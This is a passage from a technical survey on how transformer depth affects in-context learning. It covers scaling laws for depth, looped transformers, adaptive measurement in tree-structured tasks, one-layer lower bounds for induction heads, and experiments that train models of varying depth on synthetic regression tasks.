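In their third setting, Bordelon and colleagues keep the list of variances fixed and rotate the axes at random for each prompt. No direction is special on average, so training again makes $\Gamma$ a multiple of the identity, and the model takes $L$ steps of plain gradient descent. For two directions with variances of 4 and 1, the best single step leaves 11% of the variance in the answers unexplained, even with unlimited examples. Ten steps of size 0.4 leave less than 0.01%, because each step shrinks the error in each direction by 40%.

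The training data therefore determine which algorithm a deep linear model learns. It learns a fast method that works only for one covariance if that covariance is fixed during training, and a slower, more general method that needs many layers if the covariances rotate. A researcher who trained only on a fixed covariance would find no benefit from depth and might wrongly conclude that depth never matters for in-context regression.

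### Separate terms for width and depth

Bordelon and colleagues also derive a numerical law for the rotating setting. They assume that the $k$-th largest variance of the inputs falls as $k^{-\nu}$, and that the share of the answers' variance lying beyond the first $k$ directions falls as $k^{-\nu\beta}$. Large values of $\nu$ mean that a few directions dominate the inputs, and large values of $\beta$ mean that the dominant directions carry most of what the model has to learn. The error is then approximately

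$$\frac{a}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{b}{N^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{c}{P^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{d}{t^{\beta/(2+\beta)}}$$

Here $L$ is the depth, $N$ the width (the number of input features that reach the model), $P$ the number of examples and $t$ the training time. The letters $a$ to $d$ are constants.

The depth term comes from the directions the model has not yet learned. After $L$ gradient steps with a safe step size, the model has learned the directions whose variance is above roughly $1/L$. If the variances fall as $k^{-\nu}$, these are about the first $L^{1/\nu}$ directions, and the share of the signal in the remaining directions is $L^{-\beta}$.

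Because the terms add up, increasing one resource helps only until another becomes the bottleneck. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\nu$ is 2. Doubling the depth halves the depth term but leaves the width term unchanged, so if the model is too narrow, the width term soon makes up most of the error. Doubling the width cuts the width term to a quarter, and the depth would have to quadruple to shrink the depth term by the same factor. In general, the best depth for a given amount of computation grows as $N^{\nu}$, where $N$ is the width.

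Within linear attention, the depth part of this law is a better candidate for transfer than the training-time part because it depends less on the simplifications. Training the key, query and value matrices separately changes the exponent of training time from $\beta/(2+\beta)$ to $5\beta/(2+5\beta)$ (from 1/3 to 5/7 when $\beta = 1$), but leaves the depth exponent the same. Giving each layer its own matrix does not change the dynamics if the answers contain no noise, all the matrices start at zero and the learning rate grows with depth.

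The evidence for softmax attention is only experimental. Bordelon and colleagues trained softmax models of several depths, with and without feedforward blocks, and more layers again lowered the error. This supports the idea that the behaviour carries over to softmax attention, but they do not derive a depth exponent for softmax or prove that softmax layers take gradient steps. They also give the model new prompts throughout training, so the theory does not cover the memorisation that can happen when prompts repeat.

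### Looped layers

The example with prompts A and B used ten equal steps of 0.1. A model whose layers may differ can solve both prompts with only two steps, one of 0.4 that removes A's error and then one of 0.1 that removes whatever error B has left.

However, the two-step solution fits A and B too closely. A prompt C with the inputs 1 and 3 has an average squared input of 5, which is between those of A and B. The step of 0.4 reverses the sign of C's error and the step of 0.1 halves it, so the final weight is 3 instead of 2. Ten steps of 0.1 leave 0.1% of C's original error.

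*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves general results about both the speed and the fragility. It compares ordinary multilayer transformers with looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. It measures the diversity of the prompts by $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance that the inputs may have in any direction.

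Gatmiry and colleagues study a restricted version of linear attention in which each layer updates the answers but leaves the inputs unchanged, as in preconditioned gradient descent. They prove that such a model needs on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers to handle every prompt in the range, and that suitable weights exist at about this depth. With these weights, the model carries out Chebyshev iteration, a classical method that varies the step size to cover a range of variances efficiently. Gradient descent with a fixed step size needs on the order of $\kappa$ layers. For $\kappa = 100$, ignoring constants, Chebyshev iteration needs 10 layers and gradient descent needs 100.

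Without the restriction, layers can also change the inputs, and the required depth is only of order $\log\kappa$. This is because an unrestricted layer can triple the degree of the polynomial that the model computes, while a restricted layer adds a fixed amount to it. The model needs a high degree because it has to approximate division by the variance, which a low-degree polynomial cannot do over a wide range. Fu and colleagues had already shown that a looped model with a few additional layers reaches the logarithmic depth by using Newton's method to invert a matrix.

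These results establish that suitable weights exist, but not that the model also works on new covariances. Gatmiry and colleagues construct training distributions for which at least one optimal set of weights in a multilayer model has an error that grows exponentially with depth when the covariances shift. Even a shift that is exponentially small in the depth can cause a substantial error. As with prompt C, the layers cancel the errors at particular covariances and can greatly amplify them at others.

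A looped model cannot tailor its layers in this way. For restricted linear attention, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best looped weights also work on nearly any other distribution with variances in the same range, if the training data contain enough prompts near the top of that range in every direction. They also show that if adding a layer never increases the error, whatever the covariance, all the layers must have the same weights. Looped models might therefore suit systems that stop early on easy inputs.

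The experiments are small, with ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples per prompt. The input variance is the same in every direction but differs between prompts. When Gatmiry and colleagues widened the range of variances from a factor of 2 to 4 and then 8, the models needed more layers to reach a low loss. A single layer looped $L$ times did nearly as well as $L$ separate layers. The researchers then trained models on 2, 5 or 9 fixed variances and tested them on nearby values. Looped models were more robust to the change in every case, especially after training on only two variances.

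The fragility theorem concerns specially constructed training distributions, so it does not imply that every deep model with separate weights is fragile. The experiments with nearby variances suggest fragility can also arise in ordinary training, at least for small linear models with few training covariances.

Depth also matters for examples that depend on one another. In *In-context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Zhao and colleagues study sequences in which each state is a noisy linear function of the previous one. They prove that transformers whose depth grows only logarithmically can achieve error bounds comparable to those of least squares. Like the Chebyshev construction, this result shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

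### Choosing what to measure

In all the models discussed so far, later layers repeat or refine a computation on the same examples. Depth could also help by letting the output of one layer determine which information the next layer collects. A fair test has to control for how much information is collected, since each additional attention layer also allows another round of information exchange between tokens.

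Raj and Reddy therefore fix a communication budget of $M$ numbers. A one-layer model collects all $M$ numbers from the examples at once, while a model with $M$ layers collects one per layer. In their regression task, a linear attention head computes each number by multiplying every answer by its input's component along some direction and averaging the products. In a long prompt, this average is a noisy measurement of the hidden vector $w$'s component in that direction.

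Let $\Phi_\ell$ be the list of measurements after $\ell$ layers, and $V_\ell(\Phi_\ell)$ the lowest error that the model can expect at the end, given this list. The best choice for the next layer satisfies

$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell) = \min_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell \oplus \varphi)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the choice of what to measure, $\varphi$ is the result and $\oplus$ adds it to the list. This is the Bellman equation, which engineers use for planning a sequence of decisions. In a transformer, attention would take the measurements, the feedforward blocks between attention layers would choose the next one, and the last feedforward blocks would turn the complete list into an answer.

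Adaptive choices are useless if the hidden vectors come from a Gaussian distribution. Suppose one entry of $w$ has variance $v$ and the measurement noise has variance $\tau^2$. After a measurement, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{v\,\tau^2}{v+\tau^2}$$

which does not depend on the measured value. For $v = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.25$ it is 0.2, whether the measurement gave 0.1 or 3. The same holds in many dimensions, so a model can decide in advance to measure the $M$ directions with the largest prior variance. A single layer can do this as well as $M$ layers.

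This is consistent with the finding that depth helps on short prompts with Gaussian tasks. Raj and Reddy's theory takes the limit of infinitely long prompts and assumes inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction. These assumptions remove the random variation of short prompts and the changes in covariance, which are the two reasons for taking several gradient steps.

### Tasks arranged in a tree

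The situation changes if one entry of $w$ determines which other entries are nonzero. Suppose $w$ has three entries and the first is either 0.82 or −0.82. If it is positive, the second entry is 0.58 or −0.58 and the third is zero. If it is negative, the third is 0.58 or −0.58 and the second is zero. This gives four possible tasks, all equally likely.

With two layers, a model can measure the first entry and then, depending on its sign, either the second or the third. With one layer and still only two measurements, it has to choose both in advance. It could measure the first entry and the sum of the other two, since one of them is always zero. But it has to divide the sum by $\sqrt2$ to keep the measurement on the same scale, which reduces the signal from 0.58 to 0.41 while the noise stays the same.

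This disadvantage grows in a larger tree. Level $m$ below the root has $2^m$ entries, only one of which is nonzero. Measuring them all together weakens the signal by a factor of $2^{m/2}$, while an adaptive model can measure the relevant entry directly.

Raj and Reddy use a tree with eight levels, which gives 256 tasks and 255-dimensional inputs. The squared size of the relevant entry halves from each level to the next, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They estimate that combined measurements can identify about 2.8 levels before the noise hides the signal, compared with 5.6 levels for adaptive measurements. Each identified level roughly halves the remaining error, so the error stops falling at about 14% with combined measurements and 2% with adaptive ones.

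### Trained models and the key-patching test

Raj and Reddy compared three models with the same budget to see whether training produces adaptive strategies. They built a version of linear attention in which each layer's feedforward block uses the earlier measurements to set the keys for the next one.

| Model | Layers | Numbers collected per layer | Feedforward blocks | Error on the tree tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
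| A | $M$ | 1 | yes | lower than the near-optimal one-round strategy |
| B | 1 | $M$ | yes | matches the near-optimal one-round strategy |
| C | 1 | $M$ | no | matches the formula that ignores the tree |

On Gaussian tasks, all three models had about the same error, as the theory predicts. On the tree tasks, model A started to outperform model B at roughly the budget where combined measurements stop working. Model C performed worst. It can only measure the directions with the largest variance, and for this tree its error falls roughly as $1/M$ instead of exponentially.

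Model A has a feedforward block in each of its layers, so it also does more computation than B. The extra computation is unlikely to explain A's advantage, because B already matches the best strategy that Raj and Reddy could find for choosing all measurements at once. They searched numerically over a limited set of directions, so a slightly better one-layer strategy may exist.

They tested the mechanism by patching the keys, a form of activation patching. They first ran model A, which has eight layers, on a prompt from one task and recorded the keys at every layer. Then they ran it on a prompt from another task and, from some layer onwards, replaced its keys with the recorded ones. If the model always took the same measurements, replacing the keys should make little difference.

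The replacement caused large errors when the two tasks belonged to different main branches of the tree and patching started in an early layer. It did not when the tasks were close together in the tree or when patching started late. Keys from a different prompt for the same task also caused little error. This is strong evidence that the early measurements determine the later ones, as the adaptive account requires.

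Although depth makes an adaptive solution possible, training does not necessarily find the best one. Model A had a higher error than the theoretical adaptive strategy. Neither doubling the number of examples from 512 to 1,024 nor adding layers to the feedforward blocks closed this gap. The theoretical strategy follows the sign of each measurement down the tree and may not be optimal, so the best possible model could have an even lower error. Raj and Reddy leave open whether another architecture would do better than model A.

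Because the specially built architecture might favour the theory, Raj and Reddy repeated the tree experiments with standard linear attention and softmax attention, limiting every head to one-dimensional keys and values. The errors were higher overall, but the deep model still outperformed the one-layer models once the budget was large enough. Key patching gave a similar pattern with standard linear attention. The softmax comparison is less strict because a softmax head can collect a different number for each query and is not bound by the same budget.

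Raj and Reddy call the list of measurements a function vector. They suggest this might explain why researchers keep finding function vectors in the middle layers of large language models, where later layers can still act on them. Their models learn only linear regression, so the results provide no direct evidence about text. A language model could plausibly identify the task as translation from its examples and only then identify the target language, which would resemble following a path through a tree. To show that this happens, researchers would need to run a version of the key-patching test on a pretrained model, using tasks whose branches are known in advance.

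## Tasks that one layer cannot do

In linear regression, one layer gives a rough answer and further layers improve it. Some other tasks can be done by two small layers, but a single layer would have to be enormous to do them. The best-known example is the task that induction heads perform.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a prompt reads A B C D A. The model should predict B, because B followed A last time. A transformer can do this with one attention head in each of two layers. The first head stores each token's predecessor, and the second head finds the token preceded by A and copies it.

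| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Predecessor stored by the first layer | none | A | B | C | D |
| Matches "preceded by A" | no | yes | no | no | no |

The second head, the induction head proper, cannot work without the first. Olsson and colleagues point out that an attention score depends only on the two tokens involved. Before the first head acts, nothing at B's position shows that A came before it. The second head could easily find the earlier A, but copying from it would give A instead of B.

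The prompt C B A D A contains the same tokens as the previous prompt, but the right prediction is D. Without information about positions, a single layer can't distinguish the two prompts and must make the same prediction for both. With that information, it could in principle encode the whole prompt in the vector at the final token, and the feedforward block could then look up the answer, but that vector would have to grow with the length of the prompt.

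Olsson and colleagues tested whether one-layer language models are held back by a lack of access to the preceding token. They changed the attention so that each key became a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. The token-loss difference stayed small in ordinary one-layer models but became substantial in those with mixed keys. The ordinary models therefore lacked access to the preceding token, which a second layer usually provides but mixed keys can also supply.

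### The lower bound for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn this limitation into a theorem. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the width of each head's output and $p$ the number of bits of precision. If one softmax layer solves the task for every prompt of $n$ tokens, then

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant and $p$ only has to grow as $\log n$, provided the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens. The gap is exponential in the sense that $n$ is exponentially larger than $\log n$.

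In the proof, Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know her $i$-th bit. Alice may send him one message, without knowing $i$. The message needs at least $k$ bits, because otherwise two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit where they differ.

Alice and Bob can turn their problem into a prompt. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and they add another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second, the prompt is

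$$0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The earlier question mark comes just before Alice's second bit, so the right continuation is 1. Any model that solves the induction task gives Bob his answer.

Now suppose the model has one layer. The output of a head at the final token is

$$\frac{S_A + S_B}{W_A + W_B}$$

where $W_A$ is the sum of $e^{q\cdot k_j}$ over Alice's tokens, $S_A$ is the sum of $e^{q\cdot k_j}v_j$ over the same tokens, and $S_B$ and $W_B$ cover the rest of the prompt. Alice can compute her two sums alone. The query comes from the question mark, which she knows, and in the first layer her keys and values depend only on her own tokens and their positions.

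For each head, she sends Bob the average $S_A/W_A$, which has $m$ entries, and the logarithm of $W_A$. Sending these precisely enough for Bob to finish the calculation takes at most $C\,h\,m\,p$ bits in total, for some constant $C$. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, and the prompt has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so $h\,m\,p$ is at least $(n-1)/(2C)$.

The argument fails with two layers. The first layer can store a record of Bob's question mark at the bit that follows it, and an induction head uses this same record. The bit's key in the second layer then depends on Bob's choice, so Alice can no longer compute her sums in advance.

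### How much the bound rules out

The constants matter for models of realistic size. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads with 128-dimensional outputs, or about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Even if $C$ were only 1, the proof would rule out a single layer of this size only for prompts longer than about 390,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of Alice's symbols could carry 15.6 bits instead of one, and the threshold would fall to about 25,000 tokens.

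GPT-3 takes at most 2,048 tokens, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) puts current sequence lengths in the millions. The bound is relevant to long prompts, but it cannot explain why small one-layer models fail on short ones. The theorem allows any function to decode the final vector, but a real feedforward block is more limited, and training might not find the right function even if the block could compute it.

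The theorem also requires a correct answer on every prompt, but allowing errors on 10% of prompts helps only a little. If Alice's bits and Bob's choice are random, 90% accuracy still requires a message of at least $0.53k$ bits, by Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It is harder to say whether random bits resemble text, where a one-layer model can often guess the next word from the current one.

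*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that small one-layer softmax transformers also fail at function composition, even with unlimited precision. In this task, a model reads tables of two functions $g$ and $h$ and has to compute $h(g(x))$. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) shows that the task contains Bob's problem, because if $x$ is 1 and $g(1)$ is $i$, the answer is the $i$-th entry in the table of $h$.

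Models may need less attention if they also have recurrent layers, which read the prompt one token at a time. For composition with a single attention layer alone, the size has to grow at least as fast as $n\log n$. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a lower bound of only $\sqrt n$ when recurrent layers surround the attention layer. It is not known whether a size of order $\sqrt n$ is enough.

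### Tasks for one, two and three layers

*What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth* (Chen and Zou, 2024) compares four tasks of increasing difficulty. Its transformers have no feedforward blocks and use ReLU attention, which sets negative dot products to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A linear function reads the answer from the last token.

| Task | Example | Layers proved sufficient | Fewer layers |
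|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising labelled sequences | each sequence has its own label | 1 | – |
| Answering from the prompt | A=1B=2A= gives 1 | 2 | one proved insufficient |
| Recognising a pattern | AAB and CCD share a label, ABB has another | 2 | one proved insufficient |
| Answering by pattern | find the example with the same pattern as the query | 3 | one proved insufficient, two fail in experiments |

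Four prompts are enough to show why one layer fails at the second task:

- A=1B=2A= (answer 1)
- A=2B=1B= (answer 1)
- A=1B=2B= (answer 2)
- A=2B=1A= (answer 2)

All four prompts end in the same token, so they have the same query. In a single layer of ReLU attention, each token therefore contributes to the score for "1 rather than 2" independently of the other tokens. Taken together, the first two prompts have the same tokens in the same positions as the last two, so the two pairs must have the same total score. But correct answers require a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second.

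More heads don't help, because their contributions add up in the same way. But a feedforward block after the attention could solve this small example, since it can respond to combinations of tokens, so the claim that no number of heads is enough depends on leaving that block out. Chen and Zou extend the result to softmax attention, but only for a single head.

For the hardest task, Chen and Zou construct a model whose first layer identifies patterns, whose second attaches answers to examples, and whose third finds the match. Trained two-layer models did no better than chance, while three-layer models performed perfectly. Chen and Zou have not proved that two layers are insufficient.

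### Matching a longer history

An induction head matches one token, but a prediction may depend on several. In a Markov process of order $k$, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last $k$ symbols. A model can estimate these probabilities by finding earlier places where the same $k$ symbols occurred and counting which symbols came next.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that three layers with one head each are enough for a history of any length $k$, if the model has feedforward blocks and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers.

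The first layer encodes the history as one vector, giving each symbol three times the weight of the one after it. For $k = 2$, if the symbol just before a token is $a$ and the one before that is $b$, then $a$ has weight 3 and $b$ has weight 9. Dividing by their total of 12 gives the vector (0.25, 0.75), whose entries are for $a$ and $b$. The last layer compares this vector with a similar one for the two most recent symbols.

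Without normalisation, a wrong history can score higher than the correct one. For example, the dot product of (0.25, 0.75) with itself is 0.625, but its dot product with (0, 1), the vector for the history $b, b$, is 0.75. Once the model has rescaled both vectors to length one, the correct match scores 1 and the wrong one 0.95.

In the two-layer version, the first layer records only the symbols before each token, but the final query must also include the current symbol. The feedforward block builds the query by removing the oldest symbol from the vector and adding the current one. Attention-only models lack this block. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, under an assumption about attention patterns, attention-only models with one head per layer need at least $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers, which is four for $k = 10$. Results from a minimal model without feedforward blocks can therefore overestimate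 the depth that a full transformer needs.

The two-layer construction keeps depth constant but needs more precision as $k$ grows, because the weights in the packed vector span a range that grows exponentially with $k$. Each parameter needs a number of bits proportional to $k$, plus the logarithm of the sequence length.

### Many steps in a row

Another way to make the induction task harder is to repeat the lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the token that the previous lookup found. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that about $\log k$ layers are enough. Once every token has a record of where two lookups lead, the next layer can combine two of these records to cover four lookups, and the layer after that can cover eight. They also prove that this depth is necessary, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel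 computing.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a lower bound for transformers with several layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task applies $L$ functions in turn, most of which also take a number from a query as input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, followed by the starting value and the query. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most large language models, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the tokens that describe the functions cannot attend to the query. The model therefore can't combine the functions in advance, as it does with repeated lookups.

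Chen and colleagues show that $L+1$ layers solve this task with a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, while $L$ layers need a size that grows as a power of $n$. Specifically, $L$ layers fail if

$$h\,m\,p \le n^{1/2^{4L}}$$

For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even with a million tokens the right-hand side is 1.06, and every useful model is larger than that. The theorem shows that, as prompts grow, a deeper model can be exponentially smaller than a shallower one, but it sets no practical limit on a model of known size.

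The limit also holds only for a single pass through the model. A one-layer model that can write out intermediate results and read them back (chain of thought) can do the same task in $L$ written steps.

### Why one layer was enough for regression

These results are compatible with the theorems in which one layer of linear attention fits a line, because those theorems assume that each input is already in the same token as its answer. If they were in separate tokens, the first layer would have to pair them.

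A gradient step needs the product of each input with its answer. If every number in the earlier examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 has its own token, a head that attends to either the input 2 or its answer 4 has no access to the other. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions* (2023) makes this argument informally. Without information about positions, one layer cannot even distinguish these examples from 1 → 4 and 2 → 2, for which the least-squares prediction at the query 3 is 4.8 instead of 6.

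*Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes one softmax layer without positional information, assuming that the attention weights have a restricted form and that the number of examples goes to infinity. It proves that the layer's output is then nearly the same for a hidden vector and its negative, so the layer's best prediction is close to zero.

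In their experiments, with five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples, two layers succeeded if tokens could attend only to earlier tokens. This restriction helps because each token averages over a different part of the prompt, so inputs and answers mix in unequal proportions that the second layer can use. Adding positional information improved the predictions further by letting the first layer match each answer with its input.

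Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with inputs and answers in separate tokens, and it matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before its error fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer was merging inputs with answers. Training worked only with softmax in the first layer, so a purely linear minimal model would not have shown this part of the solution.

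A transformer can therefore still implement gradient descent when inputs and answers are separate tokens, but a "one-layer" regression result then corresponds to at least two layers. In text, a single example may cover many tokens. Garg and colleagues used separate tokens, so their 12-layer model probably used some of its layers to pair inputs with answers.

Theorists combine each input and its answer into one token because it simplifies the algebra. According to a footnote in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), separate tokens would add attention scores between different answers, and between answers and the inputs of other examples. The practice continues in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), where each token contains the number 1, an input and its answer.

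### Whether training finds the solution

An impossibility theorem applies to trained models too, because it shows that no weights can do the task. A construction guarantees less, since training may not find the weights it describes. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives a construction for Markov processes of every order, but its proof about gradient descent covers only order one. That proof fixes most of the model in advance and trains only the positional weights and one attention scale, in two stages. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that language models can learn to do multi-step lookups without writing out intermediate steps, but only with large amounts of training data.

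A model's failure to learn a task is also weak evidence that it is too shallow. Edelman and colleagues reported that models with a single attention head could not learn to use more than the last symbol of a higher-order Markov process. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained such models for longer, two-layer models learned processes of order four and three-layer models learned order eight, the highest they tried. The two-layer models that failed Chen and Zou's hardest task might also succeed with more training or a different set-up.

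## Experiments that vary depth on synthetic tasks

Researchers train transformers with different numbers of layers on the same synthetic task to find out what training produces at each depth. Deeper models usually make smaller errors, but it is harder to tell whether they use the same algorithm as shallow models or fail on the same prompts.

### Which method each depth resembles

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained models with 1 to 16 layers on noise-free linear regression with 8 or 16 input dimensions. They measured the average squared difference between each model's predictions and those of several textbook methods on the same prompts. For the depth comparison, they used prompts with fewer examples than input dimensions. Many linear functions fit such a prompt perfectly, so methods that agree on longer prompts give different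 answers.

One of the textbook methods was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ contains the answers and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For the earlier prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), $X^{\top}X$ is 5 and $X^{\top}y$ is 10. Least squares ($\lambda = 0$) therefore gives a weight of 2, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 1.82.

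One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to least squares. The one-layer match was still poor, much worse than the near-perfect match von Oswald and colleagues found for one layer of linear attention. A likely reason is that Akyürek and colleagues gave inputs and answers separate tokens, which are hard for a single layer to pair.

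A single iterative method that runs for more steps in deeper models could produce the same sequence of results, so models of different depths don't necessarily use different algorithms. The only version of gradient descent that used all the examples together stopped after one step. With a few more steps, gradient descent starts to resemble ridge regression, because both shrink the estimate most in directions where the inputs vary least. With many steps, it approaches least squares.

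Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise only in their large model. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the hidden weights have variance $\tau^2$, the best possible predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The model's predictions closely matched this predictor, and when the ratio was 1/4, they were about 46 times closer to it than to least squares. Matching ridge regression was therefore the best the large model could do on noisy data, whereas the shallow models' match on noise-free data showed that they fell short of the best predictor.

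They also trained probes, small networks that predict a given quantity from a model's internal vectors. In a 16-layer model with four-dimensional inputs, the probes could recover $X^{\top}y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. One gradient step from zero needs only $X^{\top}y$, so the deep model may compute the one-layer solution as a step toward a better one. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it.

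### Faster than gradient descent

If every layer took one step of plain gradient descent, a 12-layer model could take only 12 steps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found much faster progress than one such step per layer. They trained a 12-layer softmax model on 20-dimensional regression with up to 40 examples, as Garg and colleagues had done. They then froze the model and trained a new output layer at each depth to get a prediction after every layer.

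They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with the iterative Newton method. Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{\top}X$ and uses it to compute the weights:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^{\top}y$$

In one dimension $S$ and $M$ are numbers, and the relative error of the estimate is $1 - SM$. After one more step the error is

$$1 - S(2M - SM^2) = (1-SM)^2$$

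Each step of Newton's method therefore squares the error, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by a fixed factor.

Suppose $S$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A gradient step that is safe for the first direction shrinks the error in the second by only 1%, so bringing that error below 0.1% takes 688 steps. If Newton's method starts from $M = 0.01$, the same error starts at 0.99, goes to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, and falls below 0.1% after ten steps. In general, for a ratio $\kappa$ between the largest and smallest values of $S$ and a target error $\varepsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps and Newton's method $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

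From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the trained model made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some single layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Fu and colleagues also trained on inputs with variance 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and rotated the axes at random for each prompt. The final predictions still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as they had with equal variances, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to match them. A preconditioner stored in the weights, like that of a single linear layer, could not explain this because the axes kept changing.

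It is less certain that the model runs Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues prove that suitable weights can carry out $k$ iterations in $k+8$ layers, but a 12-layer model built this way would complete only four iterations, so the trained model must be doing something else to match 21. Its layers also matched the speed of BFGS, another method that uses curvature, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They add that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that is equally fast. This agrees with the theory of Gatmiry and colleagues, in which linear layers need far less depth if they can change the inputs as well as the answers.

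These measurements come from successive layers of one model, although a 24-layer model converged similarly. The readout after layer 3 of a 12-layer model may underestimate what a separately trained three-layer model could do, because layer 3 is trained to produce output that the layers above it can use, whereas the last layer of a three-layer model is trained to produce the answer.

### Many heads or more layers

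A one-layer result can also transfer in part. In *In-Context Learning with Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study a task with a fixed set of 200 tokens, each with 20 numerical features. For every prompt, they draw random coefficients and use them to label each token with a weighted sum of its features plus noise. The model is given 30 of the labels and has to predict all 200. They prove that training one layer of softmax attention leads to ridge regression on the features if the layer has at least as many heads as the prompt has examples and its weights are suitably initialized.

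A single layer has to combine several heads because a prediction can need positive weights on some answers and negative weights on others. For example, a line that passes through 3 at $x=1$ and 5 at $x=2$ has the value 7 at $x=3$. Since 7 is $2\times5 - 1\times3$, the second answer needs a positive weight and the first a negative one. A softmax head gives every answer a positive weight, and multiplying its output by a negative number makes all the weights negative.

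Yang and colleagues compared a one-layer model with 64 heads to a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. The training loss and the distance from the ridge predictions fell in the same way in both models. This held even when the coefficients had a different mean and a wider spread than in training, although the errors were larger. The four-layer model thus also showed the behaviour that the theorem describes.

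The requirement for many heads did not hold in four-layer models. With fewer than 30 heads, the one-layer model's loss stopped falling far above the minimum. With 30 heads, the loss kept falling slowly, and with 400, training became unstable. Among four-layer models, those with four heads per layer had the lowest loss after 100 seconds of training.

The four-layer models also had feedforward blocks, so extra depth may not be the only reason they needed fewer heads. Small models also had an advantage because they completed more training steps within the 100-second limit. Four heads may therefore not be the best number for longer training, but the four-layer models did not need one head per example.

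### Questions about a particular example

On some tasks a one-layer model gets no measurable benefit from its examples. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, generate pairs with the rule $y = \beta x + u$, where the slope $\beta$ is the same throughout a prompt and the noise $u$ differs between pairs. After the pairs, the prompt gives the number $z$ of one pair and a new input $x'$. The model has to predict what the answer in that pair would have been if its input had been $x'$ and its noise had stayed the same:

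$$y' = y_z + \beta\,(x' - x_z)$$

For example, if the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is (1, 5), the noise is 3. With an input of 4, the answer would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The model can estimate the slope from all the pairs, but it has to get the noise from the chosen pair.

Miller and colleagues kept the total number of heads at eight and split them across one, two, four or eight layers. With 35 examples in the prompt, deeper models had lower error, though the four-layer model came close to the eight-layer one. The one-layer model had about the same error with 50 examples as with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, attention-only models with two, four and eight layers all improved as their prompts got longer.

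Miller and colleagues attribute the benefit of depth to heads that pass information from one layer to the next. The order of the prompt suggests a more specific reason. The model predicts at the last token, which contains $x'$, while $z$ is in the token before it. In a single layer, the query at the last token depends only on $x'$ and its position, so no head can search for the chosen pair. With two layers, the first can copy $z$ into the last token and the second can use it to search. The induction task presents a similar obstacle. Estimating the slope is also difficult for one layer, because inputs and answers again have separate tokens.

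The design rules out some other explanations for the benefit of depth. The deeper models had fewer heads per layer and still did better, so their advantage did not come from having more heads. The full eight-layer model had eight feedforward blocks and the one-layer model had one, but error also fell with depth in models without feedforward blocks.

### Outside the training range

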